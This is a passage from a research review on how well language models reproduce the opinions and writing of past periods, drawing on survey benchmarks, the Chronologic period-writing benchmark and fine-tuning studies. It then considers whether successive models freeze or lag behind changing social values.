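Daryani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling each model's steps, comparing, for example, the change it predicted for 2005–2012 with the real change of 2012–2017. If a model has learned only the general trend, its steps should fit the wrong periods about as well as the right ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 fitted the right periods better, though Claude's margin was very small. GPT-5.5 did so only in the countries with four surveys, where more shuffles are possible. Qwen3.6-Plus, which had moved the ten straight-line countries furthest, showed no sign of tracking when they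 had changed.

### Countries that turned back

Countries that changed direction provide another test, because the rule that publics grow more liberal over time does not hold for them. On the map, the paths of India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe reversed between 1999 and 2023, turning by 129 to 169 degrees. Testing four models on the six countries gives 24 chances to reproduce a reversal.

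In seven of the 24 cases, the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey. A model moving in random directions would do so a third of the time, or in eight cases. Some of the seven turns also covered little distance. For Zimbabwe in 2012, Claude Opus 4.8 turned by 150 degrees but moved only 19% of the real distance. In only four cases did the model both turn sharply and move at least half of the real distance: Japan with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Indonesia with GPT-5.5, and Jordan with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Most of the time, the models kept moving in roughly the same direction.

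Six countries are too few to show which kinds of reversal models miss, but they do show that a test limited to countries with steady trends is weak, because a model can pass it without a record of what people thought in each period. American acceptance of same-sex relations, which rose until 2022 and then fell, would be a useful test for a model whose training text covers both the rise and the fall.

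### Two dates, one answer

Saha and colleagues scored predictions for older years against older surveys, a comparison missing from the map. Where opinion had moved at least moderately, a model's predictions for two different years were usually both nearer to the same survey. Depending on the model, both were nearer to the newer survey in 41–45% of pairs and to the older one in 38–42%. Each prediction was nearer to its own year's survey in 9–15% of pairs, two to three times as often as each was nearer to the other year's (about 4–6%).

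The models often failed to distinguish the two years because they made identical predictions for both. This happened in 10–56% of the pairs in which opinion had changed, depending on the model and the size of the change. It was least common with GPT-5.4 and most common with DeepSeek-V3.

Overall, naming a year improved predictions about as often as it worsened them, but the effect depended on how much opinion had changed. For pairs where opinion was stable or changed moderately, naming the year made every model's predictions slightly worse on average, seemingly because it led the model to predict change that did not happen. Using the undated prediction for both years would have been accurate for both years more often than using the dated predictions.

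That strategy fails when opinion has changed a lot. Saha and colleagues call a prediction accurate if it is within 0.10 of the survey result, so no single prediction can be accurate for two surveys more than 0.20 apart. The models' dated predictions were accurate for both years in 10–20% of the very strong pairs, so the models must hold some information about how opinion differed between the two dates.

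In these pairs, naming the older year improved 49–64% of predictions and worsened 20–29%, with an average gain of 0.03 to 0.05. Naming the newer year made almost no difference. The gain is small compared with a change in opinion of at least 0.20, and rewording the instructions had an effect of similar size. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 to think of a nationally representative survey or of 100 adults, its predictions moved by 0.06 to 0.07 on average. The broad patterns held after the rewording, but a single prediction from a single prompt is weak evidence of a model's knowledge of one year.

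Daryani's map and the benchmark also both show that the models underestimate change. Where opinion had changed very strongly and a model's prediction also changed, the predicted change was typically 26–40% as large as the real one, though its direction was usually close to correct.

### Family life, democracy and inequality

The models underestimated change more on some subjects than on others. Saha and colleagues compared topics within the pairs where opinion had moved by 0.10 or more. In the International Social Survey Programme, the models predicted both years accurately in 40% of the pairs about family and 20% of those about social inequality. In the World Values Survey, they did so in 17% of the pairs about democracy and political engagement.

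The gap is larger for the direction of change. When the models predicted a change, they got its direction right in 94% of family pairs but in only about half of the pairs on democracy and inequality. They gave identical predictions for the two years in at least a third of the pairs on those two subjects, compared with 11% of family pairs. Llama 3.3, for example, barely changed its predictions about income equality in India or about rule by experts in Iran, although opinion on both had shifted substantially.

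Ignorance of the subject doesn't explain this, because where attitudes to democracy were stable, the models predicted both years accurately in 71% of pairs, one of the best results for any topic in the World Values Survey. The size of the change doesn't explain it either, since opinion about family had moved further on average than opinion on any other topic in the same survey.

A likelier explanation is that attitudes to family life changed in a similar direction in many countries, and people have written a great deal about the change. A model can then predict that people in 1988 were less accepting of working mothers than people in 2022, even if it has never seen a survey from 1988. Attitudes to democracy depend more on national events, such as a coup, an election or an economic crisis, so support may rise in one country while it falls in its neighbour. If this explanation is right, success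 on family topics is weaker evidence of dated knowledge than it seems. Applying a shuffling test like Daryani's to family questions alone could help to check this.

The effect of naming the older year follows the same pattern. Naming the year reduced the error by an average of 0.044 for family and 0.026 for religion and moral attitudes, but increased it by 0.010 for social inequality. A study of moral opinion limited to family and sexual ethics would therefore make models look better at reproducing past views than one that also covered politics and the economy.

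The models' accuracy also varied by region, mainly when opinion had changed. In the World Values Survey, when opinion was stable, they were accurate for 71–73% of pairs from Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and Sub-Saharan Africa. When opinion had changed a lot, they were accurate for both years in 35% of pairs from Western countries, 19% from Sub-Saharan Africa and 16% from the Middle East and North Africa. A model can therefore describe a country's current opinions well and still describe poorly how they changed.

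### Consequences for the three views

The many identical predictions fit the strictest version of the averaging view, in which a model blends periods in fixed proportions. But a fixed blend does not explain why the predictions got the direction of the larger changes right, or why they improved when the older year was named.

A blend whose proportions respond weakly to the prompt would fit both. Suppose a model gives the older outlook a weight of 45% when the prompt names the older year and 5% when it names the newer one. Its prediction moves in the right direction, but by only 40% of the real change, and both predictions remain closer to the newer survey. With weights of 95% and 55%, the predicted change is the same size, but both predictions remain closer to the older survey. This would produce the two most common results in the benchmark without a fixed average. It would not explain why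 models predict change in the wrong direction on democracy, where they may lack the information.

The view that models reflect the present has modest support. The lean towards the newest survey exceeds chance in the benchmark and in two of Daryani's four models, and Liu and colleagues found that the latest wave was the closest match in the countries they kept. A comparison that does not depend on finding the nearest survey also supports this view. In all six models that Saha and colleagues tested, the undated prediction was identical to the one for the newer year more often than to the one for the older year (50% against 34% for GPT-4o). Models therefore seem to default to the recent past when a question gives no date.

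Even with that default, a model may treat a question about Morocco as one about Morocco today and answer from a picture of the country that is ten years old or was never accurate. Comparing its answers with surveys shows how accurate the picture is, and comparing them with its answers to dated prompts gives some idea of the period the model is answering for. A study that reports only the nearest survey cannot separate accuracy from period.

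The results fit least well with the view that a model holds many outlooks and the prompt selects one, at least if the outlooks are those of successive decades and the prompt gives only a year. Even where opinion had changed very strongly, each prediction was closer to its own year than to the other year in only 19–30% of pairs. Naming a country changed the same kind of prediction a lot, so models do respond to some cues about whose opinions to predict. They may separate outlooks more sharply by place than by date because writers mention where people live more often than when an opinion was common.

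These surveys also cover a short period, with the oldest answers dating from 1985. Many of the people who gave those answers were still alive and writing when the models' training text ended. Much text from 1999 and 2018 discusses the same disputes in similar words, and opinions common in one year were rarely absent in the other. Naming a year helped most where opinion had changed most, so a model that can hardly distinguish 1999 from 2018 might still distinguish 1850 from both.

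## Whether a prompt can bring back the outlook of an earlier century

Because nobody polled the public in 1850, researchers have to test whether a model can take on the outlook of such a time by comparing its output with what people wrote. They choose a passage published in, say, 1888, ask the model for a passage suited to the same date and setting, and measure how well the two match. A second program can estimate the date of the model's text from its wording, or human readers can try to pick out the genuine passage. If the model's parameters are public, researchers can also calculate the probability the model assigns to the author's actual words.

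A survey is a stronger standard than an old passage for judging a model's answers, because the passage does not show how many people agreed with it. Any question also had many acceptable answers in 1888, so a model's answer can differ from the one in the passage and still fit the period.

### Old prose in the prompt

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, by Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens, describes a direct test of prompting. The researchers took passages from books of 1905–1914, told GPT-4o the year, and asked it to continue each passage in the same style. Some prompts contained one example of period prose and others contained twenty. The researchers then estimated when each continuation was written, using a smaller language model they had trained to date American texts from 1810 to 2009.

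The estimated dates for GPT-4o's passages peaked in the twenty-first century. GPT-4o continued a 1913 passage leading into a discussion of cold light in photography by writing that the technique had "revolutionized" the taking of pictures, and mentioned its value for "wildlife and candid human photography". The researchers compared the estimated dates with those of genuine passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. GPT-4o scored 0.31 with one example and 0.35 with twenty, so the extra examples did not help. GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained only on books from 1880–1914, scored 0.006.

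Fine-tuning worked far better by this measure. After training on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations from the same decade, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002. But a program that estimates dates probably relies on coarse features of style, so the researchers turned to human readers. They selected 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One described Alsace as part of Germany, another concerned beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus, and descriptions of places outside Europe tended to include racial generalisations. For each passage they wrote a question to which it could be the answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of these pairs at a time and tested it on the rest. The fine-tuning cost $29.50 in total.

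Three expert readers judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer of 1914. They accepted 48% of the answers from the untuned GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. The readers found the task hard and agreed only moderately, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound.

A second test gave new readers four unlabelled answers and asked which one came from the period. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model 30%, GPT-4o 10% and GPT-4o-mini 4%. The 25% expected from random choice is too low a baseline for judging the fine-tuned model, because readers rarely chose the two untuned models. Readers chose the genuine passages 83 times and the fine-tuned model 45 times, but would have chosen each about 64 times if they could not tell them apart.

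Disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that" appeared in up to 20% of the untuned models' answers, depending on the model. A writer of 1914 could not have listed what nobody yet knew, so these answers described the period from outside instead of speaking in its voice. The readers judged whole passages, so their choices do not show whether they recognized the other answers by their attitudes, facts or phrasing.

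### A benchmark for the century before 1931

Models released after GPT-4o (2024) follow period style much better than it does. The evidence comes from *Chronologic*, a benchmark that Underwood and six colleagues released in 2026. Its 866 questions cover English-language writing from 1831 to 1930 and draw on 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The team avoided famous authors to reduce the chance that models had memorised the answers.

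Most questions specify a writer or a type of publication as well as a date. In one, the model must answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have in 1922 when asked how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the way and founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a British government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic to the period, so imitating the style of old writing is not enough to choose the right one.

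The team scored models in two ways. With open models, they compared the probability a model gave the genuine answer with the probabilities it gave several wrong ones. An answer's score is its average log-probability per token, much like the bits-per-character measure of Zhu and colleagues with the sign reversed, and the highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. Wording can sway this choice towards modern-sounding answers. An 1888 medical textbook calls the beat of the heart's ventricles the "real cause" of blood flow, while a current language model calls the heart's contraction and relaxation its "primary driver". "Primary driver" was rare before 1960, and it changes the meaning slightly, because "real cause" implies that there is only one.

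The figures below are the percentage of questions on which each model gave the genuine answer the highest probability. Generation questions require a short passage or line of dialogue that suits a particular context.

| Model | Fill in the gap | Generation | Knowledge and inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie (text from before 1931) | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie web | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
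| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after fine-tuning | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Talkie clearly leads on generation questions, but its score is modest. Each question has one genuine answer and three to seven wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 12.5 to 25% of the time.

The comparison with talkie web comes closest to isolating the effect of the training text. According to its model card (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*), talkie web has the same architecture as talkie and was trained on the same amount of text, but from FineWeb's modern web pages. Size and design therefore cannot explain the 11-point gap.

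Talkie's training text differs in kind as well as date. It consists of books and newspapers, which resemble the benchmark's sources more than web pages do. Talkie may have learned from some of the same books, because the benchmark's books and part of talkie's corpus both trace back to the Institutional Data Initiative, a project that releases digitised library books. The team checked four other models for memorised books, but not talkie. Talkie also has a disadvantage, because its text comes from scanned pages full of transcription errors. Levine and colleagues found that raw text of this kind gave only 30% of the performance of human transcriptions of the same works for equal computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

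The team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a modern model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 14.6 million tokens from 119 books of 1875–1924, about one token for every 18,000 in talkie's pretraining. This raised its gap-filling score from 8.6 to 36.2, close to talkie's. Its score on generation questions reached only 14.9. A model can apparently pick up a period's phrasing from a small sample of books, but learning what a particular kind of writer would have said takes more.

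### When the models write their own answers

The ranking changed when the models answered freely. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, judged whether an answer was at least as good as the genuine one without knowing which was which. For the other 346, including all the generation questions, Claude Sonnet 5 compared the answer with each genuine and wrong answer in turn. The team converted the results into a score from 0 to 100, with genuine answers averaging 90. They also trained a separate model to estimate the date that each answer's style suggested.

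| Model | Generation questions | Average error in apparent date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.2 | 84 years too modern |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 79 years too modern |
| talkie, chat version | 32.9 | 13 years too modern |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 28 years too modern |
| GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning | 53.8 | 3 years too modern |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 2 years too old |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 7 years too modern |
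| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 4 years too modern |

GPT-6 Astra scored 93 on gap-filling and 96 on knowledge, while the chat version of talkie scored 6 and 23. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples of period prose again improved style and generation but lowered the gap-filling score from 66 to 39.

A high likelihood score means that a model gives a period's phrases and opinions roughly the weight they had in the writing of the time. With such a model, a historian could ask how the probability of a conduct book's advice changed between 1850 and 1910. A high score for free answers means that a model can produce one suitable passage, perhaps after long reasoning. *Chronologic* finds no model good enough on the likelihood test to support this kind of historical research.

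The reversal is also partly due to the two tests covering different models. Likelihood is hard to measure for closed models and for models that reason before answering, so the strongest commercial models were given only the free test. Among the models given both, talkie still beat both sizes of Qwen on generation questions. It fell behind the larger Qwen on the other two types, where its chat version often seemed unable to handle the instructions. The commercial models may therefore lead because they are better at turning what they have learned into an answer, rather than because they contain more of the nineteenth century than talkie does.

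The more important experiment for the claim that a prompt selects an outlook shuffled the descriptions of context among the questions, so that GPT-5.4 answered from the wrong social position. Its score on generation questions fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its scores on the other types fell by six or seven points, so the stated context did shape the answers. GPT-5.4 kept most of its score, but every wrong context still came from the same century, and a question about Macaulay already implies much of its setting. The experiment therefore does not show how GPT-5.4 would have answered without any hint of the period.

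Models also recognise period writing better than they produce it. The team showed each model its own answers that had scored under half marks, each next to the genuine answer. The reasoning models chose the genuine answer 71–84% of the time. This suggests they have learned things about the period that don't appear when they are asked to write a passage. But they may partly be detecting machine-made prose. For example, Claude Opus 5's stated reasons for calling a fashion column supposedly from the 1870s a fake were that it named no fabrics and ended with a vague compliment.

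### Models trained on the novels of one decade

If prompts bring out only part of an outlook, further training might supply the rest. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 (the BookPAGE corpus) and fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral separately on each decade's novels, producing 21 models. Each model completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by the kind of person they described. The prompts named no year, so the researchers attribute the differences between decades to the novels.

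After training on novels from the 1950s, Llama 3 wrote the chief executive as a woman in 8% of completions, compared with 22% after training on novels from the 2010s. The share of completions in which an engaged woman's partner was also a woman rose from 2% to 12%. Some changes were less welcome. The share of completions about a defaced monument in which Muslims were the culprits rose from 22% to 48%. Madhusudan and colleagues report similar trends in the other two models.

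Fifty completions is a small sample, however. The share of women chief executives rose from 4% to 12% between the 1980s and the 1990s, which Madhusudan and colleagues link to third-wave feminism, but this is a change from two completions to six. Other results seem unlikely to reflect their decade. After training on novels from the 1950s, Llama 3 described a mathematician as black in 28% of completions and as white in 20%, although white authors wrote most of the novels.

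The novels cannot be the only source of the fine-tuned model's answers. Madhusudan and colleagues also tried an older method, which measures how often words occur near each other. It could not place the role of CEO in the 1950s novels because the term does not appear in them. The fine-tuned model answers anyway, which they count as an advantage, but it has to combine what it learned from the novels with what it had already learned about chief executives, mostly from later text.

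It is also unclear whether fine-tuning brings out something the model had already learned or adds something new. To test this, Madhusandan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini separately on novels that appear in Books3, a collection used to train some language models, and on novels that do not. They then counted the names of people and places from the novels in its output and found no significant difference. If fine-tuning mainly revived stored text, more names should have appeared from the Books3 novels. The evidence is indirect, because Google has not published Gemini's training data and the test measured names rather than attitudes.

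### Retrieval and caricature

A model retrieves a period's values if it expresses the opinions that people held then, in about the right proportions and for the reasons they gave. A modern caricature exaggerates how the period differs from the present. According to *Chronologic*, recent frontier models still produce such caricatures, although their style now suggests the right date to within a few years. In dialogue for nineteenth-century novels, they use "thee" and "thou" where these do not belong, and their female characters can become exaggeratedly pious. A novel of the 1870s may well include a devout woman, but if nearly every woman a model writes for that decade is devout, the model is reproducing what people now find striking about the period.

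A ratio can express the difference:

(model's share for the period − today's share) / (period's true share − today's share)

In an invented example, 10% of the women in current novels are pious, compared with 40% in novels of the 1870s. The ratio divides the model's change from the current figure by the 30-point difference between the periods. If 40% of the women a model writes for the 1870s are pious, the ratio is 1 and the model has matched the historical proportion. If 20% are pious, the ratio is 0.33 and the answers are still partly modern. If 85% are pious, the ratio is 2.5 and the model has produced a caricature. The team describes the pattern from reading the answers and did not count how often it occurs.

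By contrast, in the survey experiments by Saha and colleagues, models usually predicted much smaller changes in opinion than actually occurred. Models may underestimate change between 1999 and 2018 because no familiar stereotype separates those years, and exaggerate it for 1870 because one does. A model that gave every Victorian the same moderate piety would also be wrong, since people in 1876 disagreed with one another as people do now.

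A model can describe the beliefs of an earlier period accurately and still not sound like someone writing in it. One question was what a New York theosophical magazine of 1903 would have affirmed about the soul after death. The genuine passage states as fact that the personality retreats into the germ from which the body grew. One model's answer describes the doctrine correctly but begins "According to Theosophical doctrine", which a believer writing for other believers would not need to say. A moral opinion that began "many considered divorce shameful" would have the same fault.

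Researchers who train models on old text cite the limits of prompting as a reason to do so. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which introduces a model trained on English texts from 1800 to 1875, argues that current models readily imitate nineteenth-century diction but keep modern political and ethical assumptions. The paper takes this as a premise and does not measure it.

### Which parts of an outlook a prompt can reach

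Very little of this evidence is about right and wrong. More than two thirds of the questions in *Chronologic* require a model to fill gaps, recall facts or draw inferences. Some generation questions call for moral attitudes, such as what a Quaker periodical of the 1860s would have published about the treatment of American Indians, but the benchmark has no separate score for them. Madhusudan and colleagues measured who appears in a role, not whether a model's output supports the view that women should run companies. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces another historical model and uses 2,344 events to test whether it knows about events before its cutoff but not later ones.

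Yakura and colleagues gave talkie and GPT-5.5 twelve moral questions, posed as sentences to complete, but used GPT-5.5 to represent the present. A more direct test would be to tell GPT-5.5 to complete the sentences as a writer in 1930 would, then compare the spread of its verdicts with talkie's. Similar spreads would suggest that a prompt can recover the moral positions of the time. Talkie would be an imperfect reference, because Claude models rated its replies and took part in practice conversations during its post-training, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour.

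No one has yet run such a test, and so far style is the part of an outlook that prompts have been shown to bring back. GPT-4o could not write like 1913 even with twenty examples, but GPT-6 Astra usually comes close to the right decade when told the date. Prompts can bring out a period's factual knowledge nearly as well. The known positions of particular groups also seem to be present in models, since GPT-5.4's answers got worse when it had the wrong social context, but models still express these positions less convincingly than the original writers did.

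Some attitudes may appear only when the prompt uses the period's own terms. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that two of its Polish models continued the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" as a newspaper column, and the smaller one produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Given a neutral opening for a news report, the larger one wrote a birth notice. The evidence is only one sample of each kind, from models trained only on old text, but it suggests that a neutral question about Jewish life, asked in modern language, might never bring out the prejudice.

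The historian Benjamin Breen found that wording can also shift the period talkie writes from. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), an essay for the newsletter Res Obscura, he reports asking 100 copies of talkie what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, although the training text runs to 1930. One copy answered that James Buchanan was president and that Lincoln would succeed him. When prompts used more modern phrasing, talkie wrote poems like those of the 1920s, while older phrasing produced older verse forms. Talkie therefore holds a mixture of decades, and the prompt influences which one appears, much as the superposition account predicts for models in general.

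A prompt seems least able to make a model ignorant of the future. Yakura and colleagues warn that telling a modern model to adopt an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. One *Chronologic* question asks how an American army engineer of 1861 would have answered whether rifled guns would replace large smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o answered that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which scored only 16 out of 100, probably because it treated the outcome as settled. Moral hindsight could be harder to detect, because a model could avoid mentioning the Second World War and still write about eugenics with a wariness that became common only afterwards.

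Other parts of a period's outlook are missing because too little text preserves them. When Breen asked 70 copies of talkie who they were, most described themselves as men, many of them in London, with occupations typical of people who got into print, such as physician, journalist and gentleman. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) warns that models' knowledge of past literary traditions may be "thin, stereotyped, or absent", and suggests that some historical simulations may need a model pretrained on text from the period. Breen also tried to get talkie to write as if from before the eighteenth century, but no prompt produced much of the older language, probably because the model had seen so little of it.

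## Whether models freeze values or lag behind them

When prompted, recent models can write roughly in the style of 1890. Critics worry more about what happens after a model's training text ends. The model might keep the values of that text while society's values change, or it might slow that change.

### Where the freezing claim comes from

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, use the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models preserves older and less inclusive ways of thinking. Their main example is the Black Lives Matter movement. As it grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote and updated articles about earlier shootings. A model trained before the movement would have learned from the earlier, less complete coverage. Later models may miss other movements entirely,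 because the press ignores many peaceful protests, which leaves little text about them to learn from.

Bender and colleagues expected the problem to persist because they thought even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with such changes. They suggested that fine-tuning might help if someone chose the new text carefully and found a way to check what the model had learned from it.

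*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) begins with a sample exchange in which a model defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. Weidinger and colleagues link such answers to a common way of generating text, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. If 60% of the writers in the training data define a family this way, such a model can give that definition to everyone who asks.

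They also warn that a model can preserve norms that were only temporary. English speakers used to call a doctor of unknown sex "he" and now often say "they", and many gay people have reclaimed "queer", which was once a slur. A model that keeps the older usage could make such changes harder.

The philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for something much larger in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes his comparison with molten glass, which people can shape until it sets. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines the term as a state in which nobody can still change the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth. This could come about through something other than a chatbot's opinions, such as the institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence that Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*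 discusses. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on his blog Overcoming Bias, agrees with most of it but complains that MacAskill mixes up different things under this term.

People who say that language models freeze values may mean that one model's values stay the same after training, that each new model has the same values as the one before, or that society stops changing because people rely on models. Bender and colleagues were thinking of the cost of retraining, so their warning is mostly about old models staying in use. Weidinger and colleagues worry about all three, while MacAskill worries about the third. The evidence for each claim differs a great deal.

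### What stays fixed in a single model

A model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it. A model with an averaged outlook keeps the same blend of periods until the developer replaces it. One that reflects the present when it is trained goes out of date. If a model is a context-dependent mixture, its parameters fix both the range of outlooks and how prompts select among them, so an unchanged model can still give very different answers.

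Even if a model holds a context-dependent mixture of values, post-training can strongly influence which outlook is the default. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply consistently took one side. On abortion, one method raised the probability of an opposing answer by 0.68 when the preferred replies opposed it, and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.41 when they supported it.

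A prompt also cannot select values that nobody has yet written down. If a model learned only from text in which "queer" is an insult, asking it to write as a different speaker or from a different period will not bring out the later meaning. A user could explain that meaning in the prompt and the model might then follow it, but the user would have supplied the new value.

People who doubt that models freeze values point out that the text a model receives can be much newer than its parameters. A chatbot with web search can retrieve today's news, and a developer can rewrite its standing instructions without retraining it. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes how ordinary conversation and reading can change a model's stance, and how memory features, which carry information between conversations, amplify the effect. AIhub presents this as a reliability problem because it is unclear which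 of a model's beliefs should change.

Search corrects outdated facts better than outdated judgements. A chatbot that finds the 2026 Gallup poll can correctly report what share of Americans accept same-sex relations, but its own answer about whether such relations are acceptable may still be the one it learned in post-training. Standing instructions can change that answer directly, but the developer chooses the new position, which may not match public opinion.

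A model's behaviour can also change without any announcement, even when its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias towards "yes" or "no" on moral questions halved in seven weeks. The researchers used the same model identifier throughout, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A related component stayed the same to three decimal places, which makes a general fault in the measurement less likely. The researchers could not tell what had changed on the provider's side, and they describe some of their repeated measurements as pilot observations. A bias towards one word is also not a moral outlook, so the result does not show that the model's values changed.

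### How retraining produces a lag

Under the averaging view, whether successive models freeze or lag depends on how much new text each one adds. Suppose that 65% of the passages about divorce in a model's training text approve of it. The developer keeps all this text and adds 20% more, in which 90% of the passages approve. The new model's default is

(1 × 65 + 0.2 × 90) / 1.2 = 69.2%

The model has moved about four points towards a position 25 points away, so it is lagging rather than frozen. Each further release that adds 20% to the training text closes a sixth of the remaining gap. If approval in the new text rises by two points with every release, the gap eventually settles at ten points, and from then on the model's approval matches that of the new text five releases earlier. If each release instead adds the same number of documents, the old text counts for more than it does with 20%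 growth. In the long run the model keeps moving, but at about half the speed of the new text, so it falls further behind with each release.

An average can even move in the opposite direction from public opinion. If approval in the next batch of text fell from 90% to 80%, the model's average would still rise from 69% to 71%, because 80% is above 69%.

The calculation changes if earlier models wrote some of the new text. The table shows the model's default when the new human text stays at 90% and the machine-written text repeats the previous model's default.

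| Release | People write all the new text | The previous model writes a third | The previous model writes all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| First update | 69.2% | 67.8% | 65.0% |
| Second update | 72.6% | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| Third update | 75.5% | 72.4% | 65.0% |
| Fifth update | 80.0% | 76.1% | 65.0% |

A one-third share of machine-written text is plausible, since Pew found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the sampled pages published since ChatGPT's release. If approval in the human text rises steadily, that share increases the eventual lag from five releases to eight. The models freeze only when people contribute nothing new. Developers can shorten the lag by dropping old text or giving new text extra weight, which the example ignores.

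If a model reflects the present, each release replaces the previous snapshot of values, and those values lag by roughly the time since the model's most influential text was written. The survey studies estimate this lag at several years, though part of that figure comes from their method.

If a model is a context-dependent mixture, new text can add an outlook without changing the older ones. Post-training then determines whether the new outlook becomes the default, so the default may change suddenly in one release or stay the same through several. It would stay the same if a developer reused the same example replies and written principles each time. A researcher who tested only the default answers would then conclude that the model was frozen, even if each release predicted current opinion better than the last.

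### Whether answers change from version to version

Developers update their models far more often than Bender and colleagues expected. During the year that WildChat covers, the site that gathered its conversations ran three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4. However, two versions may share most of their pretraining, so a newer version was not necessarily trained on newer text.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on moral questions. Kirgis gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenes that psychologists had tested on a representative sample of Americans in 2015. In one, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Each scene tested one moral concern, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity, and the models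 rated how wrong the act was on a scale from 0 to 4.

As a group, the models judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings than its smaller and earlier ones, mainly because they gave less weight to loyalty and authority. This is evidence against the idea that successive models keep the same values.

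The result does not show whether the models were following society. Kirgis compared them with a single survey from 2015, so a model moving away from that survey could be moving towards the Americans of 2025 or away from Americans of any year. The more capable models are also not always newer. He acknowledges that he used few questions and one human sample, and that he cannot tell which stage of training caused the differences. He also suggests that models may rate disloyalty leniently because developers train them to be honest, and loyalty often conflicts with honesty. If so, the shift comes from a design decision and is weak evidence of what year the model's values come from.

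Studies of political questions found a different shift, to the right. Desmarais (2025), in *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds*, describes how Chinese scholars gave several versions of ChatGPT the 62 questions of the Political Compass, an online test of political views. Newer versions moved to the right but still leaned left on many issues, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*. *Changing Tunes* reports on a study that put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but shifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version, and the models hedged more over time.

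Kirgis's results and the political studies are compatible, because they cover different questions and models. Together they make it less plausible that models move steadily towards newer norms. A rightward shift might come from a real change in public opinion or from developers' efforts to make their chatbots more neutral. More hedging also moves a model's answers towards the middle of a left–right scale, whatever the public thinks. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, point out that studies of political drift typically assume that the language of the questions doesn't affect the result.

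Some of the change between model versions is not a change in values. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) compares three updates of GPT-3.5-Turbo between June 2023 and January 2024. Ratings on divisive topics changed more than chance would explain, but so did ratings on quality-control items, which should have stayed low and stable.

A model can also give different answers to the same question without being updated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who asked the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions twice and found that 2.8% and 7.0% of the answers differed, respectively. A change between versions is meaningful only if it is larger than this. The same paper lists a study by Naser that tracked changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models, and notes that none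 of the studies it covers reports the smallest change its method could detect.

Researchers could distinguish lagging from freezing by asking successive models and the public the same questions over the same years. Suppose public approval rises from 62% to 71% while the models' approval rises from 60% to 66%. The models' shift is then two thirds of the public's. A ratio near zero across many questions would suggest freezing, especially if public opinion had reversed on some of them.

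Researchers cannot easily run this test on past models, because companies withdraw old versions and rarely keep a public record of their answers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore recommends asking deployed models questions on many topics every day or week, since the answer to the same question may change within a month.

### Whether reliance on models could stop society changing

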